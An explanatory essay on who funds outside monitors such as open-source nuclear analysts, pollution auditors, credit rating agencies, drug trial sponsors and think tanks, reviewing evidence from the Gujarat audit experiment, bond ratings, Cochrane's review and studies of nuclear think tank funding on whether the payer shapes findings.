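# Who pays nongovernment monitors, and why their findings are believed or dismissed

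## What outside monitors do, who pays them and what independence means

A nongovernment monitor observes a state or a company and publishes what it finds. It belongs neither to government nor to the organisation it watches. Some monitors study satellite pictures. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how open-source researchers, who work from publicly available material, found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. Others, such as the investigative group Bellingcat, reconstruct military operations from social media posts and similar traces. Accounting firms audit company books, and rating agencies judge whether borrowers will repay. In artificial intelligence, benchmark makers such as Epoch AI write tests for comparing models, and evaluators such as METR test what the models can do.

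Most outside monitors cannot force anyone to do anything. Their influence depends on whether people believe them, so both the people who use their findings and those they monitor want to know who paid for the work.

### The case for outsiders

Part of the case comes from research on why governments with large spy services are still taken by surprise. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024) describes a paradox drawn from the work of Richard Betts, a leading scholar of intelligence failure. Accurate signals are always present somewhere in the intelligence system before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. If both are true, collecting more secrets will be of limited help, and much of the problem must lie in how agencies interpret what they already have.

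Secrecy can lead intelligence agencies to misread evidence. The more highly an agency classifies a report, the fewer people can see it and object, as Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* (2019) points out. The Stanford scholar Amy Zegart argues in her book *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* that limited outside scrutiny often turns flawed assessments into unquestioned truths, according to a review from NDU Press (2025). Zegart's *Understanding Nuclear Threats* (2023) compared agencies with outside analysts for an advisory board of the US Department of Energy. Agencies hire people with security clearances, draw on a narrower range of backgrounds, work more slowly and require formal peer review. Anyone can become an outside analyst, and outside analysts work faster and review one another informally, if at all. She listed more perspectives and more shareable findings as benefits of outside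 analysis, and its risks as mistakes that go viral, deliberate deception, and adversaries who learn what to hide.

Nongovernment monitors have blind spots too. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian (2023), in *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, observe that nuclear analysts cluster in the United States and Western Europe and look mostly at countries that already worry American and allied leaders, a habit they describe with the borrowed phrase "selective gaze." Monitors who look where their government is already looking are less likely to find something it has missed. Even the analysts who found the Chinese silos may have told their own government little it didn't know, though they did inform the public. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* notes that US Strategic Command all but confirmed the discovery, and judges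 that it had probably known about the sites long before.

Monitors also depend on others for access to imagery. Ashdown (2022) notes in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence* that anyone with an internet connection can use Google Earth, but that more sophisticated work needs more recent images or radar imagery. These may be prohibitively expensive, and getting them at all may depend on personal connections, the seller's release policy and what other customers have ordered.

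### Who pays, and what each payer can withhold

Six sources of support recur, and they give the payer different kinds of leverage.

- Foundations and individual donors make grants, and can decline to renew them. A donor rarely has to give a reason, so a monitor may never learn whether a finding cost it the money. Much depends on the form of the grant. On Think Tanks' *The price of independence* (2025) contrasts core funding, which supports an organisation as a whole and lets it pursue its own projects, with short project grants that tie researchers to the donor's questions.
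- Governments give grants and buy services, and can cancel both. They are often the largest buyers of satellite imagery as well, according to Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, so they matter to an analyst's supplier even where they pay the analyst nothing.
- Subscribers pay for reports or data. One subscriber can withhold very little. A few large ones can withhold a lot, and if they all work in the industry under scrutiny the monitor has a problem that the word "subscription" tends to hide.
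- Investors put in capital and expect a return. They can refuse the next round, and they often have a vote on who runs the company.
- The monitored party may choose and pay its own monitor, as companies do with their auditors. It can withhold the fee, the next contract and its cooperation.
- In-kind support means help other than cash: free computing, office space, imagery, access to an AI model. Its giver may be able to withdraw something that no other donor can replace. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, make this point about social media, where the companies generate and control the data that any study of their effects needs.

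The usual advice is to have many payers. Grupo FARO, a think tank in Ecuador, capped any single donor at 30% of its funding. But the nuclear scholar Benoît Pelopidas argued, in a discussion reported by On Think Tanks, that if one donor profits from a think tank's evidence, adding others does not necessarily reduce that donor's power and can obscure the conflict of interest. A conflict of interest is a tie of money, career or friendship that could sway a judgment, whether or not it does. Pelopidas's objection seems right where one donor supplies something irreplaceable, but weaker where all of them supply money.

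Outsiders often cannot find out who is paying. On Think Tanks cites a database from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, in which over a third of the leading US foreign policy think tanks disclosed nothing about their donors. Academic disclosure looks little better. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) searched public records for ties between the researchers behind 295 papers in leading journals and four companies: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. It found recent funding, employment or collaboration ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers revealed a link anywhere in their text. A check against journal editors' CVs showed that public records had captured just 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The 49% is therefore probably an undercount, although it includes papers where a researcher's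 only tie was a joint paper with a company employee.

### Four routes from money to findings

Funding can change a monitor's findings, but it can also shape what the monitor reports without changing any finding, by influencing which questions it asks, whom it employs and which results it leaves unpublished.

The choice of questions is the part of research that funders can most easily influence without breaking any rule. Tobacco companies funded work on causes of illness other than tobacco, and *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) argues that researchers in need of grants would drift toward questions the industry would pay for. Coca-Cola funded extensive research on sedentary lifestyles and obesity. Such research can be sound, even important, and still draw attention away from the product. In the social media papers, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found industry ties over-represented in work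 on users who share misinformation and sparse in work on platform dynamics. They concede that this does not prove that funding redirected anyone. Companies may find it easier to collaborate on some subjects than on others.

Funding also determines who does the work. A grant that pays for three engineers and no lawyer will produce engineering findings. The effect can be large across a whole field. In the same study, the best-connected 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in the leading journals almost always had a company tie. If these researchers train the next generation and sit on hiring panels, their methods spread.

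A payer can influence results without fraud. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) draws on psychological research to argue that even small favours prompt people to reciprocate, including people of good character. This tendency can affect the many choices that a study requires. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues give an example from research on Meta. A company study of benefits to well-being counted a result as significant at p < 0.1, a lenient test of whether chance could explain it. Collaborations that looked for harm around the 2020 US election used a much stricter procedure, with corrections for the number of outcomes tested. One of them found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform (p = 0.015 before correction, 0.076 after) and reported it as not significant, although even the corrected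 figure would have met the company study's threshold. Such corrections are good practice when a study tests many outcomes, so the comparison does not establish a motive, but it shows that a choice that looks honest can determine whether a finding counts as significant. Studies of pollution auditors, bond ratings and drug trials provide evidence on how often the payer actually changes the result.

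Unpublished results are the hardest to detect. Exxon produced compelling evidence of climate change in the late 1970s and kept it to itself. More often, a company publishes only its successes. Facebook employees reported that one intervention against hate speech had worked. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed, but suspect there were some failures. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models how propaganda spreads among scientists. It finds that selective sharing is most effective when the question is hard, each study is small and many scientists are working on it. Under those conditions, some studies will favour the wrong answer by chance, and a propagandist only has to share those.

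### Changing a mind or picking one

A donor can shift a monitor's views toward its own or select a monitor that already agrees with it. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) show how much damage selection alone can do.

Their example is a class of heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so some cardiologists in the 1970s judged drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, which takes days or weeks to measure. A more cautious group around Harvard wanted to count deaths, which takes years. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. Those researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on regulatory panels, and their measure became the norm even among scientists without industry money. When a large randomised trial counted deaths, it found that the drugs increased them. Estimates of the number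 of people killed range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Yet Joel Morganroth, the best known of the industry's partners, recommended the same methods both before and after he took the companies' money.

Holman and Bruner then built a model that rules out corruption. Twenty researchers choose repeatedly between treatment A, which succeeds 50% of the time, and treatment B, which succeeds 45% of the time. Each tests whichever looks better, shares the data and updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Their methods differ, so B looks better in some researchers' trials than in others'. A company funds any researcher whose method puts B's success rate more than 3 percentage points above its true value, and the money pays only for additional trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of an existing member.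 The most productive members are the most likely to be copied. Even modest funding makes the group markedly less likely to settle on A. The effect disappears if everyone starts with the same methods, because the company then has no one to single out for funding.

An independent funder can make matters worse if it rewards the most productive researchers and counts the trials that the company paid for, because the company's favourites are then rewarded by both funders. The model covers only commercial funders, but its mechanism does not depend on profit, so a charitable donor with a firm opinion and a large budget could produce the same drift.

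When a donor pays a monitor that shares its opinion, an outside observer cannot tell from that alone whether the donor influenced the monitor or chose it because they already agreed. To find out, the observer needs a record of what the monitor thought before it was paid, such as Morganroth's early papers, or a case in which the monitor changed its mind.

 

The cardiologist Roger Winkle began as another industry-funded enthusiast. After he identified a potential for deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. An observer who arrived later would have met only the researchers who still agreed with their funders. A monitor created by a donor's grant has no record from before the funding to check. Being selected by a donor does not make a monitor wrong, since the donor may have chosen it because it is right.

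### Three kinds of independence

People who call a monitor independent may mean any of three things. Financial independence means no payer with a stake in the findings could cripple the monitor by withdrawing its money. Personal independence means the people making the judgments have no career, family, friendship or shareholding ties to those they judge. Operational independence means the monitor can choose what to examine, obtain the evidence and publish without anyone's permission.

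Tideline, a hypothetical monitor, measures exhaust from ships in a large port. It is funded by small payments from 5,000 local residents, so it is financially independent. Its director spent twenty years at the port's biggest shipping line and hopes to return, so it lacks personal independence. It also lacks operational independence, because its sensors stand on the line's piers under a contract that lets the company delete passages from its reports before publication. A rival group with one anxious donor, no friends in shipping and its own boat would have personal and operational independence but not financial independence. Tideline could truthfully advertise that it takes no industry money, but readers would learn little about its reports from that.

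### When a monitor is wrong

Accountability for error means that somebody can find a mistake and that the mistake has consequences. A monitor can publish corrections and release its data so that others can check the work. Rivals can replicate the work, repeating the analysis to see whether the result holds. A court can hold the monitor liable and order it to pay for the harm that a false finding caused. Readers can also stop believing the monitor.

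Replication can quickly expose a false claim. In 2015 an Iranian opposition group announced that a company called Maritan was hiding a nuclear facility in its Tehran basement. Defense One reports that Jeffrey Lewis's team at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research group, disproved the claim within a week. The team modelled the basement and found it too small for the machinery, and it traced the opposition group's photograph of a lead door to a commercial website. But nobody was obliged to check the claim. Amateurs have also mistaken a hotel's round foundation for the start of a nuclear site, and such errors reached the public before the corrections did.

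Ashdown contrasts this with government intelligence, which is secret but has defined lines of responsibility, central standards and means of enforcement. Outside analysts work largely in the open, yet it is unclear whom they answer to, what standards apply or who could enforce them. They also lack the legal protections of state analysts, so the risk of liability could deter them from publishing a true finding about a rich company as easily as a false one.

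### Accuracy and legitimacy

The best-known account of why a correct finding can go unused comes from research on environmental policy. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) argues that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they strengthen salience, credibility and legitimacy together. An earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), defines the three terms. Information is salient if it bears on a choice someone faces, credible if the audience thinks it is technically adequate, and legitimate if the audience thinks the process behind it is unbiased and fair.

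All three are judgments an audience makes, separate from whether a finding is accurate. Most readers cannot check a satellite analysis or an AI evaluation, so they judge credibility by proxy, as Cash and colleagues put it, based on who took part, which organisation stands behind the work and whether it has been right before. Funding easily becomes another proxy. People question a monitor's legitimacy when they think it had no right to judge, or judged without hearing those concerned. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries questioned the shortage of scientists and perspectives from those countries. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian describe a similar difficulty in nuclear monitoring, where a push for transparency from powerful countries may undermine trust elsewhere, however good the images are.

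Cash and colleagues hold that information must pass some threshold on each attribute, but they do not say what the thresholds are. That makes the theory hard to test, since it is nearly always possible to find a missing attribute after a report has failed. Their account of the tensions between the attributes is more useful. Bringing decision makers into the work can make it more relevant to them but less credible to everyone else. Similarly, when a monitor lets a company comment on a draft, the company may find the process fairer, but outside readers may wonder what it asked the monitor to remove.

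## Whether the payer changes the finding: pollution auditors, bond ratings and drug trials

The most direct test of whether the payer changes a monitor's findings comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. They changed how some factories got their auditors, then had other people repeat the auditors' measurements to check their reports.

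### How the old audits worked

Gujarat has required outside pollution audits since 1996. The requirement began when farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds impact evaluations and helped pay for the one in Gujarat.) The Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, took samples, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

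No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor whose reports proved inaccurate. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

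### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
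- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors, which let the researchers check both groups.

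Auditors' reports under the old system were badly wrong. Auditors put 93% of plants within the legal limit for airborne particles from boiler chimneys, but the repeat readings put 59% of those plants above it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously low.

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
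|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and when Duflo and colleagues reweighted the sample to account for this, the reduction was 19 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 points less often at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

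Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants, but the original article gives less support for the claim about air. Most of the fall came from water pollution, where the effect was only borderline significant. The effect on air pollution was small and could have been chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system also influenced the average. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

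The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. These plants seem to have responded to truthful reports because they had the most to fear from them. According to its records, the regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit.

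### What the experiment cannot separate

All the treated plants got the whole package of changes, and the sample was too small to test each part separately, so the experiment cannot establish that auditors lie when polluters pay them and stop when somebody else does. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work alone. If a central pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, auditors known for leniency would still win business. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their readings, they could keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant.

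The fee is a further complication because it was nearly twice the old price, so auditors could now afford to take the samples. Comparing firms that worked under both systems rules out the idea that extra income made them more honest, since it would have improved their work under both. It does not rule out the simpler possibility that the fee for a given plant now covered the cost of measuring that plant's pollution.

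Two further results point to causes other than who pays. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend, though the same pool was still paying the auditors. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate when a client's readings had recently been repeated as a check, though the plant still paid them. Neither the bonus nor the check was randomly assigned on its own, and Duflo and colleagues call the second result tentative. But if both results hold, an auditor's accuracy depends a good deal on whether anyone checks the work, regardless of who pays the auditor.

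### What Gujarat adopted

The regulator's leadership approved three changes in 2012: random assignment, a set fee, and repeat measurements by academic auditors. A court had created the audit scheme, so the changes needed its approval, which came only in 2015. The regulator then introduced random assignment and the set fee. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the officials can choose who audits whom.

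3ie reports that the repeat measurements had still not begun by 2019. Officials gave no reason, although a former official said the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suspects a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. According to J-PAL, the plants now pay a fixed cost for their audits, whereas in the experiment the money came from the study's pool. Gujarat therefore stopped plants from choosing their auditors and negotiating the price, but it kept them paying for the audits and postponed the repeat measurements. The experiment did not test that version. It may still work reasonably well, since a plant that cannot dismiss its auditor has less leverage over the auditor, but the lack of repeat measurements is a serious weakness.

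India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, later found that in every case it examined, the scheme's auditors had measured noise only in the daytime and the regulator had not raised this with them. The government replied in January 2022 that it would consider publishing the audit reports.

Other states studied Gujarat's scheme, and Odisha and Andhra Pradesh held consultations on versions of it, but neither had changed its rules by 2019. National rules followed on 29 August 2025. They also assign auditors at random, and they bar auditors with personal, financial or professional links to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, with reasons in writing. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules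 2025* argues that the national system will also need pooled fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly. Pooled fees were part of Gujarat's experiment, but the state dropped them. Some people now want them for AI auditors.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings provide a cleaner, though unplanned, test of whether the payer alone changes the finding. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest American rating agencies, once made their money by selling ratings to investors. Both then switched to charging the issuer, the company or public body that sells the bond and wants a good rating.

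S&P began charging issuers in 1974, four years after Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. Anything that changed the risk of a bond, such as a recession, should have affected both ratings, so if S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's when S&P changed its payer, the change of payer was the likely cause.

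When S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase appeared only where the conflict of interest was greater, in bonds likely to bring S&P higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers have more need of a generous rating. A general change in S&P's methods should have raised its ratings more evenly.

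The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. Or issuers might have told the agency more once they were its customers, and the new information might have justified better ratings, although it is hard to see why that would happen mainly where fees were high.

Default rates provide a way to check ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for firms with more reason to press the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for the long-standing clients' bonds, which could offset some of the benefit of the better rating.

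### Reputation and the 2008 crisis

Defenders of issuer-paid ratings reply that a rater depends on its reputation, because issuers will stop paying for grades that investors don't believe. Duflo and colleagues partly agree. They think reputation gives better incentives in a market with a few large raters than in one with many small ones. They also found some signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, though that premium was evidently not enough to prevent the false reports.

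Before 2008, rating agencies gave their highest grades to securities built from American home loans that went on to fail in large numbers. Concern for reputation should have had a good chance of keeping the grades accurate, because a few old and famous agencies dominated the business and large investors relied on them. Duflo and colleagues write that recent American history suggests even a very concentrated market will not keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

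Some evidence supports the defence. Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) looked back at the crisis and found that higher-rated securities still defaulted less often than lower-rated ones over ten years, even among mortgage-backed securities and collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of other debts. The institute, an American think tank, concludes that ratings paid for by issuers give a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by government.

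But an agency can rank bonds correctly and still grade them all too high. Suppose it gives an A to bonds with a 10% chance of default and a B to bonds with a 30% chance. The A bonds are safer, but investors who believe that an A means a 1% chance will lose far more than they expected. The institute's evidence counts against the claim that the ratings were worthless, but it does not rebut the charge that issuers had bought grades that were too high across the board, which is the charge that matters for whether the payer changed the finding.

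Two other studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that business interests affect ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency that judged the same kind of CDO. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Concern for its reputation may limit how far an agency will favor issuers, but in 2008 it did not do so enough to protect the people relying on the ratings.

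### Drug trials

Medicine has far more studies of the question, though none of them assigned funding at random. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical research. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). These figures are risk ratios, meaning the share of sponsored studies with a favourable result divided by the share of independent ones. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The payer makes a noticeable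 difference, but many sponsored trials still report results that are unfavourable to the sponsor.

The estimate for results has been fairly stable. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, which summarizes an earlier edition for family doctors, gives a ratio of 1.24, based on 14 papers covering 1,588 studies. Lundh and co-authors rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the interval, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to support much of a conclusion in either direction.

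The gap does not appear to come from sloppy trials. Lundh and co-authors compared sponsored and independent studies using the standard tools for assessing risk of bias. These cover, among other things, whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether they could have known in advance who would get which treatment, and whether they kept track of everyone. The two groups did about equally well. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and researchers from knowing who received the drug (1.25, interval 1.05 to 1.50), so a reader who relied on these tools would if anything have trusted the companies more.

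The checklists assess how well researchers carried out a trial, so they are poor at detecting bias introduced before the trial begins or after the data are in. A company might test its drug against a weak dose of a rival's, and the comparison would favor its product even if random assignment and blinding were perfect. The reviewers listed the choice of questions, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions among the ways a sponsor can influence the outcome, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, complained that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

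A company may know more about its drug than an outsider does and pay for large trials only when success looks likely. Its trials would then turn out well more often even without bias, which could explain some of the gap. Lundh and co-authors nonetheless write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, a stronger causal claim than this kind of comparison can support.

However, the innocent explanation does not easily account for one of their findings. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with the studies' own results (0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Choosing promising drugs could explain good results, but not conclusions that go beyond what the results support. The finding rests on only six papers, so it is only suggestive.

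### Donors with nothing to sell

In all these cases, the payer stood to gain commercially from a particular finding. Many monitors depend instead on a foundation or a rich individual with no commercial stake in what they find, and the results apply to them to different degrees.

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors paid from a pool of research money were much more accurate than those the plants paid. This result is somewhat encouraging for donor-funded monitoring, but few donors give money the way the pool did. It paid a fixed fee to randomly selected auditors, and in the second year it paid more for accuracy. A foundation usually picks its grantee and can decline to renew the grant, so it has much the same power over the monitor as a plant had under the old system. But a plant wanted a low reading at a low price, while a donor may want the truth, or may want support for something it already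 believes. The experiment included no donor seeking such support, so it did not test how a monitor would treat one.

Research on ratings shows that having someone other than the monitored party pay does not by itself remove the pressure on the monitor. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an American agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors may have wanted these upgrades because regulations tie the capital they must hold to a bond's rating, so a higher rating let them buy riskier, more profitable bonds while holding less capital. The study is a draft, but it weakens the assumption that the users of a finding always want it to be accurate.

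A rating agency's owners, as well as its customers, can affect its ratings. After Moody's went public in 2000, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of its shares. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these two had important investments more favourably than S&P did, especially when the investments were larger and had been held longer. A monitor's donor who owns shares in the organisation being monitored resembles these shareholders, even if the gift is charitable. The evidence from ratings is much weaker for a donor with no such holdings, because the bias grew with the money at stake.

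The drug review's ratios apply least well to nongovernment monitors. They compare companies with all other sponsors, so charities and public funders are part of the baseline, and the review could not detect whether they also leaned towards answers they liked. Its finding about checklists applies more widely because it concerns the limits of the checklists, not the payer's motives. If a foundation's grantees studied only the dangers the foundation already feared, all their studies could still pass the checklists.

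## Foundations, governments and arms makers as funders of nuclear weapons analysis

Companies and governments that build nuclear weapons or rely on them for defence fund outside analysts of those weapons, as do foundations that want to reduce the danger. Many of the analysts work at think tanks, institutes that study policy and try to influence it. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined the money from companies and governments to test a claim by the scholars Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka that institutions which support the existing nuclear order get funding and access, and those that challenge it do not.

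### The 45 institutions and their donors

Egeland and Pelopidas took the top 40 institutions in each of two categories, foreign policy and defence, from a University of Pennsylvania ranking of the world's think tanks for 2017. Because the lists overlapped, this gave them 53 institutions. They dropped seven that disclosed too little about their donors, and Transparency International because it works on corruption. Most of the remaining 45 are in Europe or the United States.

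A funder counted as having a vested interest if it was a company that helps build or maintain nuclear weapons, or one of 39 governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence. The 39 included every NATO member at the time, so a grant from the Dutch foreign ministry counted the same as one from Lockheed Martin.

Egeland and Pelopidas report that all 45 institutions disclosed money from at least one such payer, with 58% disclosing money from companies, 91% from governments and 56% from both. Those percentages correspond to 26, 41 and 25 institutions, which would put 42 in at least one group, not 45. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument, but the breadth of the definition does. With 39 governments on the list, a Western foreign policy institute would have struggled to avoid them all, so the near-universal figure is weak evidence of how dependent any institution was.

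The size of the donations is more informative. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, ranked first for defence, disclosed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 nuclear weapons companies in fiscal year 2018. Chatham House in London listed at most $467,000 from companies, but between $2 million and $4.5 million from governments. Some institutions received very little. Because many publish only ranges or partial lists, Egeland and Pelopidas could not measure how much each institution depended on these donors, or tell whether the money went to its nuclear policy staff.

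### Thirteen interviews

The study examined the effects of this funding through interviews with nine current or former think tank staff and four grant managers from two governments, an arms company and a foundation. Outright censorship was rare but did occur. One researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Another had worked at a think tank that closed when its biggest donor, a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons, suddenly withdrew its grant. The interviewee was certain that the donor withdrew because of the think tank's critical work on deterrence.

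Self-censorship was much more common, and all but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it. Asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one replied "all the time." Some grant managers expected this. The arms company's manager had little interest in the research itself but hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said that recipients knew they might lose their funding if they were "very disloyal."

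Egeland and Pelopidas give most weight to what they call perspective filtering. Funders decide which institutes, topics and people get money, so views that suit funders become more common even if no analyst changes what they write. Holman and Bruner's model of drug research produced the same effect through selection alone.

The study's design cannot show how large any of these effects are. Egeland and Pelopidas found some interviewees through other interviewees and did not intend the group to be representative. People frustrated with their donors may have been more willing to talk. Every institution in the sample took the money, so there was no unfunded group for comparison, and the study did not systematically compare what institutions published with what they received. Caution may also have other causes. An institute that wants officials to listen may recommend small changes because officials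 won't consider large ones, whoever is paying. Egeland and Pelopidas say their evidence makes Craig and Ruzicka's claim plausible but does not prove it.

### The think tanks' reply

Think tanks accused of bias usually point to their independence policies and to publications their funders would not have chosen. A study of 12 think tanks found that 21 companies with nuclear weapons contracts gave them $10 million in 2020. When the researchers contacted the institutions before publication, some pointed to their policies on intellectual independence and their reports on nuclear arms control, according to Responsible Statecraft's *How the nuclear weapons industry is dominating think tank research*. The researchers replied that staff may not realise how far funders' interests affect their work, so a policy cannot rule out bias. They acknowledged that their research did not prove any influence.

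This answer is weak because it is hard to refute. If neither a written policy nor an unwelcome report counts as evidence of independence, it is unclear what would. Pelopidas gave a better answer at the Quincy Institute panel *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025). He accepted that analysts sincerely believe what they write, but argued that funders' expectations lead think tanks to hire people who already agree with them. An independence policy can stop a donor from editing a report, but it does not affect who is hired to write it. He also noted that leading think tanks recommend small adjustments to nuclear arsenals, although the United States and Russia dismantled about 80% of theirs in roughly a decade from the mid-1980s.

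Publications can still count in a think tank's favour, particularly when a funder saw a draft and did not get all the changes it wanted. Leaked emails showed that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, let the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) comment on a draft report about Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. A think tank with several documented cases like this would have a stronger defence of its independence than one with only a policy on its website.

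Egeland and Pelopidas sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. In their article, they suggest that the public should treat think tanks with large donations from vested interests as public relations operations. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, a summary for a general audience, they write that they value and rely on the work of many of these think tanks, and that their main worry is the effect on the field as a whole. Their evidence, thirteen interviews and a set of donor lists, supports this milder position much better.

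### The Quincy Institute's figures

The Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, has used its donor database to add up the money that think tanks disclose. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money*, published in January 2025, covers 50 American think tanks from 2019 to 2023.

| Payer | Disclosed total, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|
| Foreign governments and the businesses they own | more than $110 million |
| US government | at least $1.49 billion, of which about $1.4 billion went to the RAND Corporation |
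| Large defence companies | more than $34.7 million |

The true totals are probably higher, because Quincy used the bottom of each funding range that a think tank published, and 18 of the 50 published nothing about their funding. Quincy rated nine of the others as fully transparent and 23 as partly transparent.

Quincy aims to expose "the dangerous consequences of an overly militarized American foreign policy," and gives this as one reason for tracking money from governments and defence companies. It left out foundations and individual donors for lack of resources, so a think tank funded entirely by one billionaire with strong views would show no funding in the database. Quincy has donors too, and its staff promoted the tracker in an email that asked supporters for money. It gave itself four stars out of five for disclosure. Anyone can check its figures against the think tanks' own reports,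 so readers don't have to rely on its good faith, and it states that none of the data implies causation. It is less careful in describing other people's research, saying in its brief that Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed "dozens" of staff and grant managers when they interviewed 13.

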